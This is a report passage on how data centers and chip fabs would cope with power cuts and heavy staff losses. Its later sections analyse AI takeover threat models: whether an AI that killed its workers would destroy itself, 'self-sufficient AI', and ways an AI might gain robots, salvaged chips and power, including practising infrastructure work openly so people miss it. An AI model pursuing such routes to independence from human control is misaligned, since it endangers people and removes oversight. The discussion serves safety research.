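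Once a data center switches to generators, it can run only as long as its fuel lasts. Data centers commonly store enough diesel for one to three days at full load. A diesel generator produces about 15 kilowatt-hours per gallon, so a 100-megawatt site burns about 160,000 gallons a day, or about 18 tanker trucks' worth.

An operator can make the fuel last longer by shutting down servers. If the site cuts its load to a tenth, a three-day supply lasts about a month. Generators running continuously also need an oil change every few hundred hours, or every two or three weeks. At a tenth of the load, the operator can run the generators in rotation, so the fuel would probably run out before the oil needed changing. But somebody has to decide to cut the load early, because a site that runs at full power for two days and then cuts to a tenth has only ten more days.

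These limits matter only if fuel deliveries stop, as they might in a blackout that also disables fuel depots. Only 65 percent of organizations in the Uptime Institute's 2026 resiliency survey said their risk assessments covered fuel supplies.

Some AI data centers generate power on site from natural gas, so they don't need fuel trucks but still depend on pipeline crews. Large gas turbines typically need a first inspection of the parts around the flame after about 8,000 hours, or 11 months of continuous use. A turbine may run past that point, but the risk of damage grows. Solar panels with batteries need no fuel and lose capacity slowly, so a small site that ran on them might last longest. No public record shows a large data center running on solar panels and batteries for years without maintenance crews.

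### What a fab automates

Modern fabs automate much of the work people once did by hand. Overhead vehicles carry wafers between machines in sealed boxes, and software decides which batch goes where. People mostly maintain and repair the machines and adjust the process when chips come out wrong.

Small lapses in that work add up because a wafer passes through so many steps. If a chip needs 1,000 steps and each has a 0.01 percent chance of ruining it, about 90 percent of chips come out usable. If the chance at each step rises to 0.1 percent, about 37 percent are usable, and at 0.5 percent fewer than 1 percent are. A technician might not notice the difference between 0.01 and 0.1 percent.

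An error early in the process may also show up only in tests weeks later, after thousands more wafers have passed through the same machine. A fab that starts 1,000 wafers a day and takes 30 days to find a fault could have 30,000 bad wafers in progress. In 2019 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had to scrap wafers because of a faulty batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that fabs use to print patterns. TSMC had its full staff available to trace the cause, but said the problem still cut its revenue by about $550 million in one quarter.

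No one knows how fast the share of usable chips would fall if staff were missing. The arithmetic shows only that a fab is sensitive to small errors. Its machines monitor themselves and stop when measurements drift too far, so some errors would idle machines instead of producing bad chips.

### Power cuts and restarts

A power cut of a few minutes can stop a fab for weeks. In June 2019 the power failed for about 13 minutes in Yokkaichi, Japan, where Toshiba Memory (now Kioxia) and Western Digital made memory chips. The companies expected normal production to resume about a month later. A power failure can ruin wafers that are in furnaces or chemical baths, because those steps depend on exact temperature and timing. When pumps and air filters stop, particles can also settle in machines that have to stay almost perfectly clean.

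During the Texas freeze of February 2021, Austin's utility told the city's chip fabs to shut down while the state's grid operators were shedding load. Samsung had some warning and said it had taken steps to protect its equipment and wafers, but its fab took roughly six weeks, until about the end of March, to return to near-normal production. Infineon, a German chipmaker, expected its Austin fab to need until June.

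Engineers have to clean and recalibrate machines after a shutdown, then run test wafers to check them before production resumes. Like a black start, this work needs more people than steady running does. With half the engineers, a six-week restart might take about twelve weeks if the work could be split evenly. If the missing engineers included everyone who could recalibrate one essential type of machine, the restart might never finish.

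An unreliable grid would therefore halt a fab's production for far longer than the power cuts themselves last. If a fab needs six uninterrupted weeks to restart and power cuts come at random, once a year on average, a restart has about an 89 percent chance of finishing before the next cut. If the cuts come once a month on average, the chance is about 25 percent, and the fab would spend most of its time recovering.

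The evidence that short power cuts cause long stoppages is strong, because companies have repeatedly reported the losses to investors. The effect of missing staff on a restart is an inference, since none of these fabs had lost a large share of its workforce.

### Supplies and toolmakers

Fabs also use large amounts of very pure water and nitrogen around the clock. Nitrogen usually comes from a plant on or near the site, often run by a gas company with its own operators. Chemicals and special gases arrive by truck and can be stored, so losing their suppliers would take longer to stop production.

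Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, two Ukrainian companies made roughly half of the world's chip-grade neon, a gas used in the lasers that print patterns on wafers. Both stopped production after the invasion. Prices rose sharply, but chipmakers kept going with stocks and other suppliers. In a lethal pandemic, those other suppliers would be losing workers too.

Help from toolmakers' engineers is harder to stockpile. Suppose that local teams can solve 95 percent of faults, the share that the ASML engineer in Arizona gave, that each machine has one serious fault a month, and that nobody can help with the rest. A machine would then run for 20 months on average before it had a fault that the local team could not fix, and half the machines would have stopped after about 14 months. If staff losses meant that the team could solve only 80 percent of faults, half the machines would have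 stopped after about three months.

The calculation assumes one fault a month and that local engineers never learn to fix the harder faults. The memory maker YMTC evidently did learn to fix them, but it had research engineers to assign to the repairs.

### Fabs in lockdown

Shanghai's lockdown in the spring of 2022 is the closest thing to a test of fabs in an epidemic. The city confined most residents to their homes for about two months. SMIC and Hua Hong, two large Chinese chipmakers, kept their Shanghai fabs running by having staff live on site. SMIC reported using about 97 percent of its capacity in the second quarter, down from about 100 percent in the first. Those figures include its fabs in other cities, so production in Shanghai may have fallen further.

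A fab that normally rotates four crews could in principle run this way for some weeks with two crews, each working 84 hours a week. The lockdown also suggests that on-site housing, which Mulhall and colleagues recommend for vital workers, can work in a fab.

Almost all the workers Shanghai's fabs lost access to during the lockdown were still alive, so they could answer questions by phone, and the companies could swap tired crews once the authorities allowed it. Suppliers outside the city kept making chemicals and parts, although deliveries were difficult. The lockdown is therefore firm evidence that a fab can cope with two months of isolation, but little evidence of how it would cope if many of its staff died.

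### Moving production to a new country

Some of what a fab's staff know is tacit, as companies discover when they build a copy elsewhere. Intel responded with a method called Copy Exactly, in which engineers reproduce a working fab down to details with no known effect on the chips. The method makes sense only if engineers cannot be sure which details matter.

TSMC fell behind schedule on its Arizona fab even though it had experienced people to send there. In July 2023 it postponed the start of production from 2024 to 2025, saying that too few local workers had the skills to install the equipment. It brought in technicians from Taiwan. Arizona's construction unions disputed the shortage and accused TSMC of using it as an excuse to bring in foreign workers.

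A TSMC executive said in 2024 that the share of usable chips in the Arizona fab's early production was slightly higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. This is evidence that a new workforce can learn to run a fab within a few years when experts come to help. It is weak evidence about running a fab with too few people, because the shortage TSMC described was of installation workers.

Entry-level technicians can learn their first tasks in courses of 8 to 10 weeks, and a full technician's degree in the United States takes about two years. New people could therefore take over the more routine jobs fairly soon after mass deaths. Engineers who can find out why a process has stopped working would be harder to replace, and according to the earlier calculation of lost skills, a fab could lose some of that expertise at fairly low mortality.

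### Data centers and fabs compared

If a data center and a chip fab each permanently lost 60 percent of their staff while the grid stayed up, the data center could still fill its usual shifts, provided enough electrical and cooling technicians survived. The fab might run for a time on long shifts, but it would probably have lost some skills altogether and have too few engineers to keep every machine properly adjusted.

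| | Data center | Chip fab |
|---|---|---|
| Early effect of severe staff loss | Failed servers stay out of use, and capacity shrinks slowly | Machines stand idle longer, and more chips are defective |
| Likely cause of a full stop | A power or cooling fault that nobody fixes in time | A skill, part or chemical that nobody can replace, or a power cut |
| Effect of a one-hour power cut | None if batteries and generators work | Weeks of lost production |
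| Firmest evidence | Server and chip failure records | Recovery times after power cuts |
| Weakest point in the evidence | How long cooling and power equipment runs without maintenance | How many staff a fab can lose before it stops |

A data center might also have a much better chance of restarting than a fab. Its staff could bring back one hall at a time and leave the rest off, as long as they had power, cooling and a network connection. A fab can make fewer chips, but each chip still has to pass through every step, so restarting half of the process yields no finished chips.

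The fab's shutdown would affect the data center slowly. At the failure rate derived from Meta's figures, about two-thirds of the installed chips would still work after five years. Most of those would be in servers with at least one dead chip, so the remaining computing power would depend heavily on technicians who could take the servers apart and combine the working parts.

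## What partial or near-total mortality would mean for an AI that depends on these workers

Today's AI systems run on chips in data centers, so they depend on the people who supply the power, replace the parts and build new chips. If a pandemic killed enough of those people, the AI would stop working. Some AI safety researchers think this dependence would give an AI a reason not to cause such a catastrophe. Their debate rests on argument and expert judgment that nobody has tested, and the forecasts come from a few people writing in newsletters and magazines.

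### The self-defeat argument

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dying within the same second. AI Impacts, a group that researches the long-term consequences of AI, replied that an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself too. Both sides of a conflict can lose, so the AI wins only if it can keep operating afterwards.

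The argument has four premises. The AI has long-term goals, which it can pursue only if it survives. It gets its electricity from an external grid that people run and repair. Its chips wear out, and making new ones requires an extremely complicated supply chain that depends on a few companies at each step and on knowledge that is largely in engineers' heads. The AI has never tested whether it could do all this work itself.

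The grid would fail first, long before the chips wore out. Without operators or repair crews it might last anywhere from days to months, and a data center's backup diesel would add only a few days at full load. AI Impacts puts the lifetime of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most AI systems run on, at about five to seven years, and Meta's failure figures imply a somewhat longer one.

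AI Impacts accepts that a very capable AI might work out how to run a grid or a fab, but argues that the AI could not be confident of its skills until it had tried them. Robots with hands as good as a person's would help, but most people have good hands and still cannot do an engineer's job without training. AI Impacts also thinks an AI would struggle to get all the people with the relevant skills to work for it, because they are numerous and live in many countries.

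The AI could practice running fabs and power grids before it lost the workers. AI Impacts thinks people would notice this much more easily than they would notice an AI lying about its goals, because such work is hard to hide. But chipmakers and data center companies want AI to take over more of this work, so an AI might get most of its practice openly, as part of an ordinary commercial project.

One reader commented that AI Impacts had not tried to solve these problems from the AI's point of view and had overlooked obvious partial solutions. The reader agreed that a power-seeking AI would need people for some time, but thought the interesting question was how long.

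In the Scientific American opinion article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the policy research organization RAND, writes that he and two colleagues identified four things an AI would need in order to cause human extinction, including the ability to keep operating without human support. Society would start to collapse before everyone had died, so an AI that failed along with it could not finish killing everyone. AI Impacts asks whether an AI would have reason to kill everyone and Vermeer asks whether it could, but both answers depend on how long the AI could operate without people.

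### What an AI might use instead

Critics of the self-defeat argument reply that an AI would need only enough power, chips and machinery to keep some copies of itself running while it rebuilt the rest of the economy.

Chips would be the easiest need for the AI to meet. If everyone died, existing chips would remain, including new ones still in warehouses. An AI that couldn't replace them could make them last by using a few at a time and keeping them cool and clean. Some critics think it could do without fabs for decades this way. That estimate comes from general reasoning about how chips age, because nobody has run AI hardware for that long.

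Electricity is harder to replace. Solar panels need no fuel and can last about 30 years, so a small system with batteries might power a few servers long after the grid had failed. But many home solar systems shut off when the grid does, so a person or robot would have to rewire them. A few rooftops also could not power an AI that needs thousands of chips at once. On-site gas plants produce more power but still need pipelines and maintenance.

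Salvaged chips and solar panels are useful only if something can move, connect and repair them, so the critics' case depends on robots. In the usual version, the AI acquires a modest robot workforce with its own power supply and a way to build more robots, then expands over many years. On this plan, the AI needs a few working sites rather than an industrial economy. No one knows whether so few sites could be enough, because no industrial site makes and maintains everything it uses.

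The reply also concedes part of the AI Impacts argument, because an AI without such a workforce would be taking a large risk. AI Impacts concludes only that an AI that killed everyone before securing its own supply chain would risk destroying itself.

### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. In a January 2026 essay in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, along with the chips, robots and industry that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every person suddenly died.

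To survive without these workers, AI systems would have to maintain and eventually replace their power supply and buildings. To grow, they could at first make their software more efficient and run more copies of themselves on the same chips. Once those gains ran out, they would have to mine raw materials, make chips and build power plants. They would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and protect themselves against rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra writes that current AI systems clearly cannot do all this.

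Her definition depends on deployment as well as ability. An AI might be able to run power plants while people still do the work. If those people all died, the AI could struggle to build and deploy robots before the grid failed.

Cotra expects AI companies, fabs and toolmakers to race to hand work over to AI once it can do the work. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years, in part because the AI industry is lightly regulated and adopts technology quickly. That reasoning fits chipmakers better than the grid, where licensing and certification rules for operators could remain in place after human operators are no longer technically necessary.

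She thinks that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

In a later 2026 essay in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described three stages of automation. A sector reaches adequacy when its machines can produce anything at all without people. It reaches parity when removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people would. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner no longer helps a computer.

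Cotra writes that no major sector has reached even adequacy, so removing everyone would cut output to zero. Farming is highly mechanized, and she expects that yields would fall by well over 90 percent without machines, but production would still stop without people because nobody would drive the tractors. She thinks AI research may already be close to adequacy, while AI production, which includes chips, fabs and power plants, would get there later.

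Her claim applies to a sector that loses all its workers, not one that loses half of them. The 100 percent figure also describes long-run production, and a hydroelectric plant might keep running for weeks after its last operator had gone.

An AI that reached adequacy would still shrink if machines made new chips and generators more slowly than the old ones wore out. Line crews face the same problem when faults occur faster than they can repair them.

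### The exchange between Cotra and Lee

In June 2026 the magazine Asterisk published *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics. They disagreed about when AI could become self-sufficient and how many people it would need until then.

| Question | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI be self-sufficient? | More likely than not within 10 years | Under 10% chance within 20 years; median of 50 years; 10–20% chance of never |
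| What mainly holds back humanoid robots? | Probably their intelligence | Their hands, durability and repair costs |
| How many people might sustain AI before then? | Plausibly thousands, alongside millions of robots | Far more than thousands, perhaps tens of millions |

If Cotra is right about robots, the machines that factories already make could quickly become useful as AI improves. Lee argues that better AI would still leave them with clumsy hands and parts that wear out, and that a robot that has to return to the factory every week is not economically viable, however good its software is.

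Lee is cautious because robots took longer to spread than he expected. Six years earlier, he had watched a small delivery robot work well on a university campus and thought such robots would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. Waymo has working driverless cars, but Lee expects scaling up to take years. These examples are good evidence that a working prototype can be a long way from mass use. They are weaker evidence about chipmaking, where a company that needs more workers may have much more to gain from automation than a lunch delivery service does.

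Cotra and Lee also discussed that incentive. Lee pointed out that replacing a fab's workers would save their salaries but might not make the fab much faster. Cotra answered that building more fabs would bring the greater benefit, because she expects chip production to fall short of demand. Lee agreed that this would be profitable but wondered whether the real obstacle was moving expertise from Taiwan to new sites.

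He imagined everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing while the machines and textbooks remained. He thought the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the fabs, because so much of the knowledge is tacit. Cotra replied that companies would have a financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a more intelligent AI could learn what was missing by reading and experimenting.

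Her first answer works only if the training happens while the experts are alive. The second could work after their deaths, but the AI would need a working fab to experiment in, along with power, chemicals and spare parts. Intel's practice of copying details with no known effect suggests that textbooks would leave a lot for the AI to discover. An AI that needed five years to learn to run a fab would have to keep everything else going for those five years.

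Cotra asked whether a thousand people doing unskilled work under an AI population's direction could sustain it long before robots could replace human workers. Lee thought an AI-run society with willing human workers was possible a decade or more before that point, but that it would need tens of millions of people. He later said he didn't know whether the number was millions or hundreds of millions. He also doubted that people would accept such an arrangement.

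Cotra explained that she was imagining millions of robots doing most of the work and a few thousand people doing the rest. Lee still disagreed, because the remaining human tasks would be spread around the world. A robot might do 99 percent of the work at a mine, but somebody would have to be there for the other 1 percent. Each site would therefore need its own people, like the ten control rooms in the earlier example, even if they had little to do.

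Cotra and Lee disagreed much less about the present. Cotra guessed that it currently takes tens of millions of people to sustain the world's AI systems, and Lee agreed, though neither had counted them. The ALLFED estimate of 27 million vital workers can't be used to check this guess, because it covers one country's basic needs for three months.

Cotra wants researchers to map every step of AI production and record whether people or machines do each task. They could then track how many people AI needs over time. She thinks it matters a great deal whether that number is a million or a thousand, because an AI that depended on only a few thousand people might find it much easier to secure their help.

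Cotra and Lee also considered whether an AI much more intelligent than people might skip humanoid robots by inventing tiny machines that copy themselves. Cotra thinks it is hard to give this a very low probability, while Lee thinks it could take decades. No such machine exists, so the evidence about fabs and robots does little to settle the question.

### The robots that exist

Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and production was doubling every six months, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research institute Epoch AI. Most of these robots cannot do much useful work, and customers mainly buy them for research or marketing. The growth supports Cotra's point that robot bodies are already in production, but their current uses support Lee's point that they are still far from replacing workers.

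Even if the robots became useful overnight, making enough of them would take years. Each needs 20 to 40 precision gearboxes, which let small motors move heavy limbs. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world's current supply of two gearbox types would be enough for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year if nobody else used any. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think factories could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible.

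A robot with very dexterous hands might need three or more times as many gearboxes, so manufacturers might have to choose between making a few capable robots and many clumsy ones. Lee thinks many cheap robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after engineers redesigned other machines with larger knobs.

Robot factories also need people. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 40,000 construction workers and then 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers. A pandemic that killed many workers would therefore slow the production of the robots that might replace them. Robots could eventually build other robots, but the estimates are for factories run by people.

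Chipmakers have begun to develop robots for their own plants. Samsung created a permanent team for this in September 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants*. The team will probably start with equipment maintenance, which contractors and on-site engineers do now. A possible model is Dextro, a robot that the toolmaker Lam Research launched in 2024 to install and clean parts that wear out.

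Samsung's team is still at an early stage, deciding where the robots will travel and how to store the parts. It must also standardize maintenance procedures, which vary from machine to machine. An industry source told the newspaper that fabs should be easier to automate than places where general-purpose robots would work, because routes and equipment in a fab are fixed. That favors specialized robots, which Lee expects to do most of a job while a person does the rest.

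Samsung has also joined its rivals SK hynix and Micron in an effort to standardize robot chargers so that each could work with any manufacturer's robots (Uko, 2026, *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*). Companies have little reason to do this unless they expect to use many robots. Samsung plans to make its factories AI-driven by 2030. But the reports on its robots give no figures for how long the robots take to do a task or how often people have to step in, according to Exame's *Não é só o smartphone* (2026). The plans are therefore evidence of what Samsung wants, but only weak evidence of how soon a fab could run without its engineers.

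Meta is testing data center robots that swap network cables, restart servers, reseat hardware and cut power to equipment. Two of them have been working on cables at an Iowa campus since June 2025. They are slower than technicians and work under supervision, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which draws on WIRED's interviews with current and former Meta workers.

One worker feared that robots could replace 80 percent of the human workload, according to TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*. Even if that estimate is right, the remaining 20 percent could include the jobs needed to keep the site open, such as fixing a cooling fault. Robots that restart servers and swap cables would slow the gradual loss of computing power, but they would do little to prevent a sudden shutdown unless they could also repair chillers and switchgear.

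Data center workers are also a tiny part of the workforce an AI needs. AI data centers typically employ only 15 to 300 people, according to an analysis cited in Information Age's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs*. Replacing all of them would still leave the AI dependent on line crews, plant operators and the suppliers of fuel and parts. If companies automated most of the work and cut staff to match, the smaller crews could also be more fragile.

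### Near-total mortality

If a pandemic killed almost everyone, too few people would be left to operate and repair services, so it would hardly matter whether those services degraded gradually or failed abruptly past a threshold. That difference matters when a site has lost a third or half of its staff.

The only difference would be how long the services lasted. Automatic controls and stored fuel might keep some equipment running for a while, but after a blackout nobody could restart the grid. The files that make up an AI model could survive on storage drives, but someone or something would have to restore power and load them again.

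The argument that an AI would defeat itself by killing the workers it depends on is strongest for near-total mortality, because it then doesn't rest on uncertain estimates of minimum staffing. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, "or else they would be taking themselves down with us." The main uncertainty is when AI could become self-sufficient. Current robots are far from able to replace the entire workforce, so a dependent AI would have to rely on whatever hardware it could salvage.

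An AI could lose its infrastructure in a catastrophe that fell well short of human extinction, because a small, scattered population could survive without a working grid. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilization that leaves some people alive, and argues that evidence for one does not establish the other.

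### Partial mortality

If a large part of the workforce survived, the effect on the AI would depend much more on how services respond to staff loss than it would under near-total mortality. If services failed after losing a small share of their staff, even a limited catastrophe could cut off the AI's power or supply of chips. An AI that wanted to survive would then have a strong reason to avoid any event that killed many workers.

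This deterrent would be weaker if services degraded gradually. The AI would lose computing power and maintenance roughly in proportion to the loss of workers, and it might accept some loss for a goal it valued more. Evidence that essential services can cope with heavy staff losses is therefore reassuring about a natural pandemic, but it weakens the case for relying on an AI's dependence on workers to keep people safe.

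Delayed failure makes the deterrent harder to judge. The AI could lose as much as it would if systems failed at a low threshold of staff loss, but months or years later. An AI that expected to have enough robots by then might not be deterred, although its robot factories could be short of workers and parts for the same reasons.

The deterrent also depends on what the AI wants. To keep existing copies running, it needs power, cooling and working chips, but it could do without new chips for several years. To keep expanding, it also needs fabs, which are probably more sensitive to the loss of specialists. A catastrophe that left most data centers running could therefore still ruin the plans of an AI that wanted far more computing power.

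An AI could also lose its power supply because of survivors' decisions, even if enough skilled workers were alive to provide it. If electricity were scarce, a government might cut off data centers before hospitals and waterworks. If people believed that an AI had caused the deaths, they would have a strong reason to switch it off, and many workers might refuse to maintain its equipment. No past event shows how survivors would respond, but Lee doubts that people would accept working under an AI's direction.

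Dependence could also give an AI a reason to help during a natural pandemic, for example by working with employers to protect essential workers. But it gives the AI only an indirect reason to protect people whose work it doesn't need, such as children or retirees, which is that workers may stay home to care for their families, as they did in earlier epidemics. Neither reason can replace caring about people for their own sake.

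### When the deterrent fails

An AI could misjudge how much it depends on people. Planners disagree widely about how many workers essential services need, and Cotra and Lee disagree just as widely about how many a more automated AI industry would need. An AI that learned from the same evidence could make the same mistakes. A cautious AI might hold back because of the uncertainty, while an overconfident one might act on a badly wrong estimate. That mistake would destroy the AI too, but only after people had died.

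An AI might also not value its own survival. AI Impacts notes that some people kill others and then themselves. It also acknowledges that an AI might lack long-term goals, in which case the self-defeat argument would not apply, but argues that such an AI would have less reason to kill everyone because it would gain less from controlling resources. Even without that motive, an AI with a badly specified short-term goal could cause great harm, and its dependence on people would not restrain it if it had no interest in what happened afterwards.

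If several AI systems had the ability to cause a catastrophe, the deterrent would have to work on each of them. It also would not stop a person who used an AI to do harm and did not care whether the AI survived. Sienicki and Sienicki treat human misuse and organizational failure as separate routes to catastrophe, and an AI's concern for its own survival may have no effect on either.

The deterrent would also disappear once AI no longer needed people. Cotra forecasts that this will more likely than not happen within ten years, while Lee's median forecast is fifty years. Cotra expects an ambiguous period before then, when AI does most of the research, robots do much of the physical work, and nobody is sure whether the remaining people are still irreplaceable. An AI would be especially likely to misjudge its dependence during that period, because it might be almost self-sufficient but lack a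 few skills it had never needed to use.

Even an AI that still needed people could be dangerous. Cotra thinks AI systems might take over and keep control while people continued to do essential physical work. An AI that depends on workers has a reason to keep them alive, but it does not have to leave them in charge. She therefore argues that developers should put safety measures in place before AI becomes self-sufficient.

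Cotra suggests asking how an AI that wanted to take over would make itself self-sufficient, and watching for those steps. But companies are already trying to automate fabs and data centers for profit. A new maintenance robot in a fab would make the AI less dependent on people whether or not the AI planned to take over.
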